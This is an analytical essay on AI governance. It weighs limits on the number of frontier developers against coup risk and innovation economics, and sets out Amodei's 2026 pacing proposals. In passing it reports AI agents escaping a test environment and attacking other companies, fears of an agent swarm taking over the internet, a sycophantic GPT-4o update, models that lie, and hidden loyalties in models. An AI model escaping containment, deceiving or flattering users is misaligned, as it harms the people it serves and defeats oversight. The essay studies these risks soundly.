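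The objection is therefore very strong against a single developer and much weaker, though not negligible, against three. Davidson and colleagues think that even with several equally capable companies, there is a serious risk of a coup by an executive or a senior official. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly (a market with a few dominant firms) has undesirable political and social consequences as well as economic ones. They want regulators to set rules for such firms in advance, which they expect to work better than antitrust suits afterwards.

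A group of three developers might also shrink. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of developers to fall as training costs rise, and say that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that it is not one in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The leading group has been fairly stable so far, since the three companies closest to the lead in late 2026 were also the only three that had topped a well-known test of difficult science questions by April 2025.

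If the leader did start to pull away from its rivals, a government could require it to help them keep up. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. (Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips.) This would limit the lead, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

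### Private and government monopolies

A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would still be subject to a government. The government starts with much more force, and it can monitor the company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. Forethought's paper on AGI and world government therefore considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling the world.

If a company did gain that much power, though, it would be badly suited to governing. Company boards exist to protect investors, and nobody has tested them at running a country. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would make that person a dictator, and one that obeyed the largest shareholders would put a small fraction of society in charge.

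A government monopoly begins with more legitimacy, at least in a democracy, but has fewer people to restrain it. If the president controls the AI and the army, the remaining checks are courts, legislators, voters and other countries. Other countries could threaten war or stop supplying parts for making chips. Voters might lose influence, because a government that earns its revenue from AI no longer needs prosperous taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues compare this to how some oil-rich governments become less accountable.

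Forethought's paper on world government favours a government-led project over a private one, whereas its *AI-Enabled Coups* favours partnerships with private companies over nationalisation. The two papers are partly answering different questions. The paper on world government assumes that the first project might gain supreme political power and considers who should then hold it, and it says that its advice leaves out some other considerations. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about preventing anyone from gaining that much power, so its advice seems the better guide while that is still possible.

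### The political dispute of 2026

Critics in the September 2026 debate about pausing raised a more immediate version of the objection. They worried less about a future coup than about companies choosing their own rules now.

Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier developer, and said Anthropic would admit them without waiting for the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf wants the government to do the regulating.

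Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can fine banks that refuse. Karpf also mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one, and won't want to offend a future employer. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators properly, the evaluators aren't independent. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, an American energy company.

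The pay gap probably matters less than the lack of legal power. Bank supervisors also earn much less than many of the bankers they watch, and banks still answer their questions. Giving evaluators public funding and a legal right of access, and barring them for a few years from joining the companies they inspect, would meet most of Karpf's criticism.

Hanley and Rao are equally suspicious of the antitrust exemption that the companies wanted. According to the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group where both work, they argue that developers can coordinate on safety without an exemption. They propose a standards body with broad membership and government supervision, which would set safeguards without ending competition. Such a body is a good way to agree on common tests but is less suited to an agreed pause, because government supervision doesn't by itself protect rivals who limit output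 together from antitrust law.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that the companies' requests would each free them from existing legal constraints. They have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and federal law that overrides state law. Her criticism is fair for collusion and state law. A special regulator is more ordinary, since aviation and nuclear power have them too, but one that deals with the same three companies every day would be easy to capture.

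These critics can accept that AI is dangerous and still object to letting the companies that created the danger decide how to manage it. The objection applies to a group of three companies as much as to a monopoly.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Supporters of a single project can reply that they would divide control of it. In the arrangement Davidson and colleagues describe, different teams would handle different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and any job using a lot of computing power would need several signatures. Right after training, staff would compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in different places, so that anyone could later check whether the model had been altered.

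A determined leader could abolish such rules. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so rules that remove easy chances could prevent most attempts. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about the later stages, when AI has replaced most of the staff whose signatures the rules require. A sole project also has no rivals that customers could turn to if they stopped trusting it, so it follows its rules only as long as its leaders choose to.

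Another reply is to give several countries a vote, so that the others can resist if one of them becomes authoritarian. Forethought recommends weighting the votes and keeping the weights fixed. Giving every country one vote would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote instead, a country could take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. However, fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

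Forethought would admit only democracies at first. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern. In the likely member countries, 31% thought so, which is still high enough to be a concern.

MacAskill's draft treaty gives the United States a majority of the votes, so it would restrain an American government that had become authoritarian only on the major decisions it lists. The allies would also have influence because some of them supply much of what chip factories need, though only until the project could make its own chips. But if those countries joined the project, countries outside it could no longer restrain it by withholding the same supplies.

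A time limit may be unenforceable once the project no longer needs its members' consent, so the limit would work better if the members kept control of something the project still needed, such as its chips or electricity.

Outside auditors would help regardless of how many developers there are, but to find a secret loyalty they would need access to the model's weights, training data and training code, as well as AI tools nearly as good as the developer's own.

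| Safeguard | What it needs | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | Internal rules, logs and joint approvals | Nothing new needed, so a project could start at once |
| Courts and legislatures | Access to the project and technical expertise | The institutions, but not enough expertise |
| Votes for several countries | A treaty and a joint organisation | Neither |
| Time limits | A treaty and a way to enforce it | Neither |
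| Outside auditors | A secure right of access and independent funding | Auditors such as METR, whose access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic |
| Supervised standards body | Legal authority, compulsory membership and official oversight | The Frontier Model Forum, which Lawfare says lacks all three |

Most of the safeguards that would restrain a project's leaders against their will don't exist yet. If a government merged the developers before negotiating the treaty, it would be asking the most powerful organisation in the world to accept limits voluntarily. Auditors with legal powers could start work while there are still several developers, and rivals could check the auditors' findings.

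## The objection from innovation economics

Economists who study innovation worry that if the law keeps newcomers away from the frontier, the companies already there will have less reason to innovate, delaying any benefits from the next AI models. The theory behind this objection is solid, but the evidence is mixed. Many advocates of limiting the number of developers would welcome such a slowdown.

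### Established firms and newcomers

In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition can discourage invention. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains that research costs money, so a firm does it only if it expects extra profit for a while afterwards. If rivals copy every improvement immediately, the firm never earns that profit. Schumpeter also thought that firms with market power could pay for research out of their earnings. Patents rest on similar reasoning, since they reward inventors with a temporary monopoly.

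Kenneth Arrow showed how the conclusion could be reversed. A monopolist that invents a better product mostly takes customers from itself. If it earns $10 billion a year and the new product would earn $12 billion, the invention is worth $2 billion a year to the monopolist but $12 billion a year to a newcomer that would displace it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the monopolist's incentive as P′ − P, where P is its profit before the invention and P′ its profit afterwards, while an inventor serving a competitive industry gains all of P′. These formulas apply to large inventions. For a small cost saving, the monopolist still has the weaker incentive, because it sells fewer units than a competitive industry would and so saves less in total.

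Arrow used "monopoly" to mean an industry with barriers to entry. He treated a firm with a temporary lead that newcomers could overtake as closer to competition. By that standard, a legal barrier to entry harms invention more than a small number of developers does, so an open market with three developers is better for invention than a closed one with nine.

Later work complicates Arrow's result. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 1982 argument by Gilbert and Newbery that a monopolist may outspend a newcomer to keep it out of the market. If a monopoly earns $10 billion and two rivals would earn $4 billion each, the newcomer gains $4 billion by entering, but the monopolist loses $6 billion by letting it in. This incentive disappears if the law already keeps the newcomer out. *Product Innovation Incentives* also shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product rather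 than a cheaper way of making an old one. In one of its models, a monopolist selling both products has more reason to invent than a firm whose rival sells the old one, provided the new product is better. New AI models are usually better than old ones, so Arrow's argument may be weaker for AI than for an industry such as steelmaking.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) examined which effect is stronger in practice. They matched American patents to the accounts of 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins, on a scale where 1 means prices only just cover costs. Patenting rose with competition up to about 0.95, a 5% margin, and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

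In their explanation, the effect of competition on invention depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms are level, tougher competition reduces the profits they make by staying level, so each tries harder to get ahead. A firm that is well behind earns little anyway, and tougher competition reduces what it would gain by catching up, so it tries less. Rivals are mostly level when competition is weak, so more competition speeds up invention. When competition is already fierce, more industries consist of a leader and a follower with less reason to catch up, so further competition slows invention.

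Invention also affects competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues looked at changes in competition that had other causes: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market, and measures that followed investigations by Britain's monopolies commission. The curve kept its shape. It also did so when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

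Other studies have not always found the inverted U. Griffith and Van Reenen's survey reports that Hashmi found competition associated with less innovation in American data, while Beneito and colleagues found the opposite in Spain. Correa argued that the original result came from a badly specified model. He found a positive relationship before 1982, when the United States set up a specialised patent appeals court, and none afterwards. Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, though they add that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the survey does report the unfavourable studies.

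Profit margins are also a poor guide to the effect of having three developers instead of nine. Studies of single industries are more informative. Igami and Uetake studied hard disk makers, which merged until only three global producers remained. They estimated that adding a second and then a third firm increases innovation, but that the gains from adding more are unclear. Goettler and Gordon, by contrast, estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD, although customers were better off with AMD because prices were lower. But computer chips last for years, so a monopolist has to improve them to persuade owners to buy again. Customers mostly pay for AI models by the month or by use, so a sole developer could keep earning money from the same model.

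If frontier AI resembles the hard disk industry, going from nine developers to three would do little to reduce innovation or delay AI development. Going from three to one would reduce innovation and delay development much more.

### How long a race takes

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled invention as a race for a single prize. Suppose n firms are each trying to make the same breakthrough, and each succeeds at a constant rate h per year. The chance that one firm has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance that none of them has is e^(−nht). The expected wait for the first success is therefore

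1/(nh).

If h is 0.2, one firm alone would take five years on average, two firms would take two and a half, and five firms would take one. Cutting the field from five firms to two multiplies the average wait by 2.5, as long as each firm tries as hard as before.

The remaining firms would probably spend more on research if some of their rivals were removed. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start, and each spends less when it has more rivals because it is less likely to win. If doubling a firm's rate of success takes four times the spending, and interest is ignored, cutting five firms to two raises each remaining firm's rate from 0.2 to 0.25 a year. The average wait is then two years, rather than the two and a half it would be if their rates stayed at 0.2.

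Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption and found the opposite reaction. Their firms pay for most of their research as they go, and stop when one of them wins. A firm with many rivals tries harder, because if it doesn't win soon, a rival probably will. Removing three of the five firms therefore makes the other two try less hard. With the same cost of effort and no fixed cost, each survivor's rate falls to 0.15 and the wait is 3.3 years. Frontier developers pay in both ways, committing to data centres years ahead and paying salaries and rent every month.

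A merger is different because the surviving firms take over the chips and staff of the others. If five equal developers merge into two equal ones, each has 2.5 times the resources of an original developer. The effect on the speed of development then depends on the returns to scale.

| Case | Rate per firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 0.20 | 1 year |
| Two, with unchanged effort | 0.20 | 2.5 years |
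| Two, paying in advance (Loury) | 0.25 | 2 years |
| Two, paying as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 0.15 | 3.3 years |
| Two with the resources of five, if doubling the rate takes four times the resources | 0.32 | 1.6 years |
| The same, if doubling resources doubles the rate | 0.50 | 1 year |
| The same, if doubling resources triples the rate | 0.85 | 0.6 years |

A merger can speed up progress, but only if a large developer is more than proportionally better at research than a small one. Goldstein and Salib give a reason to doubt that it is. A model's capability rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, and doubling its performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. But merged developers can stop training near-duplicates of each other's models and share their secrets, and some breakthroughs may need a training run that neither could run alone. A merger is therefore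 a risky way to slow progress, and closing a developer without passing its chips to the others is much more reliable.

As with accidents, these figures exaggerate the effect of the number of developers if they use the same methods, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together.

Loury also concluded that racing firms spend more than is best for society and that too many of them enter, because each ignores the losses it causes the others. This is an argument for fewer competitors unrelated to safety. But new knowledge also benefits people who did not pay for it, and according to Griffith and Van Reenen, most empirical work finds that this benefit is larger than the waste, so society as a whole probably does too little research.

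### When delay is the aim

An economist and an advocate of limiting the number of developers could agree on every number in that table and still disagree about policy. Suppose a limit delays a new model by 18 months, and that model could lead to both a cancer treatment and an AI that its developers cannot control. People could die waiting for the treatment, but the delay might give safety researchers the time they need. Showing that a limit slows progress therefore doesn't answer advocates who want the delay for safety reasons.

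Drawing on Aghion and Peter Howitt, Goldstein and Salib argue that innovation is greatest when firms face some competition but can still profit from their inventions. They think AI may already be near that point, with about four companies at the frontier and others following quickly, so they advise doing nothing for now about any market power in AI. In a footnote they say they are very sympathetic to people who would slow AI because it might threaten humanity's existence, but they treat this concern as unrelated to market power. The two seem related, because if the present market produces nearly the fastest possible progress, it is close to the worst one for people who want delay.

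The inverted U also suggests that governments could slow AI by making competition so fierce that nobody profits from a new model, for instance by forcing every developer to publish its weights immediately. This might well reduce investment, but it would also give the models to criminals and hostile states. Few advocates of limiting the number of developers would like this approach, so they evidently want more than to slow AI.

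Part of the objection still applies even if delay is desirable, because limiting the number of developers could also narrow the range of research, raise prices, restrict access and hold back work on safety.

### Fewer research approaches

When research begins, nobody knows which line of enquiry is best. Arrow concluded that research should therefore start with a wide variety of approaches and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Goldstein and Salib think AI is still at this stage, because leading experts disagree deeply about the way forward. They argue that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

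The same reasoning applies to the search for safer designs. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of producing a reliable method of control, the chance that at least one works is 67%, compared with 36% for two approaches.

But five developers may not pursue five different approaches. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 came from three rival companies, and all were "reasoning" models trained with reinforcement learning. Competitors copy what works, and a company in a close race has little time for a method that might take three years to work. A single project could deliberately fund several teams to try different approaches. It might even coordinate them better than competing firms would. Arrow pointed out that choosing the next step well requires information to flow freely between projects, and competing firms have good reason to prevent that.

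A government might not actually keep several teams going. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist C. J. Hitch described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, any company could build a prototype at its own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them all before choosing one. By the early 1960s, the Air Force usually chose from drawings and paid for only one design, because development could cost $2 billion. Companies promised too much to win the contract and then faced no further competition. Frontier models are also expensive enough to tempt a government to pick a winner early.

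A limit would harm innovation less if it covered only the largest training runs. It would then mainly hold back ideas that work only at large scale, because very few people could try them.

### Prices, access and natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek warn that a dominant developer could raise prices and extend its power to the products that others build on its models. Competition has coincided with steep price cuts so far. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) in early 2025, and that the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. Better technology must explain part of the fall. Still, a presentation on merger policy for ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, concludes that it is hard to find mergers whose benefit to innovation outweighs the likely rise in prices.

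How much of this harm a limit would cause depends partly on whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly. If it is, competition would probably disappear even without a limit; otherwise, the limit would cause the higher prices.

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. Besides high training costs and low running costs, they pointed out that one company could make several kinds of model more cheaply than separate companies could, and that being first was a large advantage. Goldstein and Salib have four main replies:

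- Training costs should be compared with the size of the market. On their rough figures for OpenAI, $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion of revenue, which leaves room for several firms.
- Followers can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for about $5 million, and it was far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. (The $5 million leaves out earlier research, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge.)
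- Having more users no longer helps much, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems in virtual environments and not by learning from customers' data.
- Customers have different tastes, and may pay for one model to write code and another to write prose.

Later events partly support each side. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023, but by November 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring model. However, the three main companies they named at the frontier were still the top three in late 2026. The best open-weight models also trailed the leader by a wide margin on the harder tests introduced in October 2026, which suggests that catching up is slower than Goldstein and Salib believed. Frontier AI looks more like a market with room for a few firms than a natural monopoly.

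People who oppose early antitrust action tend to see more competition than this. Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* lists eight companies as evidence that nobody has captured the market, but some of them, such as Perplexity, are better known for products than for frontier models. Perault, who consults for technology companies, makes the better point that customers can easily switch between chatbots or use several at once. This limits what even three firms can charge. But he was writing when chatbots stored little about their users except past prompts, and customers will find it harder to leave a system that has access to their files and a record of their habits.

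History gives some reason to worry about access. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) compares AI with the telegraph, which Western Union came to dominate in the United States. In 1883 a ten-word message cost 38 cents there, while a twenty-word message cost 25 cents in England, about a third as much per word. Frazier attributes the lower price to European competition, but the British Post Office had run the telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870. The comparison is therefore evidence against an unregulated private monopoly, and provides little evidence about the effects of competition.

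Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. Goldstein and Salib oppose this because they expect it to slow innovation, but that reason doesn't apply to people who want slower innovation. Supporters of a limit who also accept strict regulation can therefore answer the economists' concerns about high prices and poor access more easily than the rest of their objection.

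### Invention in safety

Delay may not help if a limit slows safety research as much as everything else. Suppose that with five developers, a dangerous capability is three years away and a reliable way to control it is four years away, so the world is exposed for one year. If a limit makes both take 2.5 times as long, they arrive after 7.5 and 10 years, and the exposure lasts 2.5 years. But if the limit delays only the capability, the control method is ready 3.5 years before it is needed.

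The effect of limiting developers on safety research therefore depends largely on who does the research. Arrow expected companies to neglect basic research because most of the benefit goes to others, and he noted that universities, governments and private individuals did most of it. Some safety research also mostly benefits others. For example, a way to detect deception in one company's model could be useful to every developer. If public institutions do much of this work, it could continue at almost the same speed with fewer developers. However, researchers at these institutions need access to frontier models, and a sole developer could refuse them without fearing that a more open rival would benefit from their work.

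Frazier proposes that governments provide public computing power and support joint research on shared problems, including how to make AI do what people intend. His aim is to help new companies compete, but these measures would be at least as useful if the number of frontier developers were limited.

A sole developer's incentives to invest in safety are mixed. It could publish safety research without helping a competitor, and it would gain more than a developer with rivals from preventing an accident that might discredit the whole industry. But Arrow's argument about replacing one's own product applies to safety too, because a safer model brings in little extra money if customers have nowhere else to go.

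### Safety as a selling point

Like Hadshar and Davidson, Frazier thinks rivals will build safer models if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. He adds that buyers must have a real choice of models. He expects demand for safer models especially from big companies, whose boards and insurers have reason to ask about risks before the company signs a contract. Amodei hopes for something similar, which he calls a "race to the top".

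He offers little evidence. He suggests that executives may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because of Grok's risks, but gives no sales figures. He also points to laws such as California's SB 53, which require developers to disclose more about safety. Disclosure could help, though few customers can check a claim that a model won't deceive its developers.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 gives some support to each side. An update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. On that reading, users had rewarded the flattery in the short run. But they also noticed it and complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Deception by a more capable model might be much harder to notice, and even users who notice may not leave. One LessWrong commenter, for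 example, switched to more capable models despite their lies.

Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete its records or leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, since nearly all the victims would be other people. Competition should therefore improve reliability and security for customers more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Frazier himself accepts that having many frontier developers may make loss of control and model theft more likely, but he considers that risk worth taking to avoid stagnation.

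Governments could narrow the gap by making developers liable for harm to third parties and requiring them to insure against it. Safer models would then cost less to insure, which would give developers a financial reason to compete on reducing dangers that their customers ignore. This would work best for accidents of moderate size. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and liability would give a developer little reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

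## Slowing the leaders without capping their number

A government could try to slow progress at the frontier without limiting how many companies work there. Supporters of pacing would let newcomers in and slow whoever is ahead, to give safety researchers, regulators and cyberdefenders time to keep up. Such a rule could help challengers or protect the leaders, depending on how legislators write it.

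### What the employees asked for

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development.

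The signatories wanted mechanisms for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. They did not propose a pace of development or a limit on the number of developers. Some signatories also came from companies challenging the leaders. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

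Pacing is milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this comparison in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing also differs from safety regulation. A government could slow development without setting any safety standards, and even people who dislike regulation might prefer that to a panicked nationalisation later. Leicht describes three methods of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

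### Amodei's two plans

Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for pacing in September. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

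His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult (hence the request for an antitrust waiver).
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls.

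None of these steps caps the number of American developers, but the export controls on chips, which Amodei supports to try to hold back Chinese competitors, are a barrier to entry for Chinese developers.

In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block training as well as release. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, developers could not take a model past certain levels of capability unless safety and security improved to match. Parekh notes that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

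Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, disagrees. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than use Amodei's capability thresholds. But he supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and considers the speed limit promising.

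### How the speed limit would work

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better ones. Developers already do this to some extent, for example when a model writes code that filters training data. At the extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding the process. Amodei wants to prevent this extreme version without forbidding the ordinary one.

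Under his proposal, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, but the company may still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

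Lifland's model estimates how much these measures would delay dangerous capabilities:

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed for law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Adopted by Anthropic | About 2 and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Training postponed by at least 6 weeks | Under way at Anthropic | 2 or 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

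These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for the two waits assume that the rule stays in force while AI takes over AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A wait usually delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs the company

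w(1 − 1/s) days.

If s is 1.5, for example, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little under five days. If s is only 1.1, it sets research back by little more than one. The rule therefore has almost no effect while each model is only slightly more useful for research than the last, and more effect as the jumps get bigger, which is a good property for a rule against runaway progress. The formula leaves out the knock-on effects of delaying each later model slightly.

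In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days per generation of models would add up to a delay of 84 days. This assumes that an AI that nobody can stop is six generations away and that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic and still finds the delay hopelessly inadequate. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

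Postponing the training run achieves less than it appears to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true commercially, since a model released six weeks late loses six weeks of sales. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, which is why Lifland's model shows a delay of only days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

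The work done during the postponement may do more good than the delay itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### A leader and a follower six months behind

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If capability is measured in months of ordinary progress, the leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0. One possible law would halve the speed of only whichever developer has the best model, while another would halve everyone's speed. The table shows both developers' capability a year later under each law.

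| Rule | Leader | Follower | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18 | 12 | 6 months |
| Only the best model slowed | 12 | 12 | None |
| Everyone slowed | 12 | 6 | 12 months |

Both laws hold the frontier at 12 instead of 18, so they give safety researchers the same amount of extra time. But they have opposite effects on competition. If the law slows only the leader, the follower catches up within the year. If it slows everyone, the follower stays as far behind in capability as before and needs twice as long to catch up, so the leader can sell the better model for longer.

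Amodei's waiting period would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". That might mean greater than the best model on the market, in which case only the leader would have to wait, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, followers near the frontier would have to wait too.

Even if a wait applied only to the leader, followers would catch up slowly. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets the leader back 20 to 30 days per generation. A follower six months behind would need six to nine generations to catch up, or nearly forty if the wait were 14 days.

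*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This might help challengers more. If the limits meant a common ceiling, followers could catch up beneath it, as they could under a single ceiling set through the SAFE AI Act.

### Exemptions for small firms

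Supporters of pacing can also protect newcomers by exempting small companies. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Quartz (2026), the requirement would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on research and sold nothing would be exempt from the heavier duties in both California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal would cover it as soon as it trained a large enough model, because research spending alone can meet the proposal's financial threshold.

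A small firm is not necessarily a challenger. A company that adapts other developers' models for hospitals may always be small, and exempting it reduces its paperwork without adding a competitor at the frontier. A company that hopes to overtake Anthropic will probably have to spend more than $1 billion first, so under Anthropic's proposal it would lose the exemption at about the point where it becomes a serious competitor. People who worry about rich, reckless newcomers will like this, and it probably does little harm to careful ones, because a company spending that much can afford the tests.

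Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the revenue thresholds in such laws protect them from extra compliance work. They may be right, because a large customer that has to manage its own risks can demand the same documents from an exempt supplier, and investors will look ahead to the year when the company loses its exemption. Legislators could reduce the second problem by phasing in duties over a year or two after a company crosses the threshold.

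### Do the leaders' rules protect the leaders?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

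This answer is convincing for start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, but less convincing for companies that want to replace those models. Anthropic could gain from a thriving market of customers and still prefer fewer rivals.

Trent (2026) repeated the charge after the September essay, writing in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' statement, answers such accusations in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* by saying that he knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. He is probably right, but a sincere person can still propose a rule that benefits their employer.

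A better test is how much a rule would burden the company proposing it. SB 53 put little burden on the leaders. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it acknowledged that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This seems to be common among the laws that pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the stricter ones failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

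Anthropic wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as its own. It also had the highest-scoring model in November 2026, so a rule that slowed only the best model would apply to Anthropic first.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the voluntary measures. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the measures to end the company's lead, though one day's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence.

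Sacks's charge applies best to the parts of Amodei's plan that require judgment. If an agency can block training whenever the risk is unacceptable, it has to decide what counts as unacceptable, and the leading companies will have the most experts available to advise it. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. A fixed waiting period would give officials less to interpret, though they would still have to decide which models it covered and whether to extend it.

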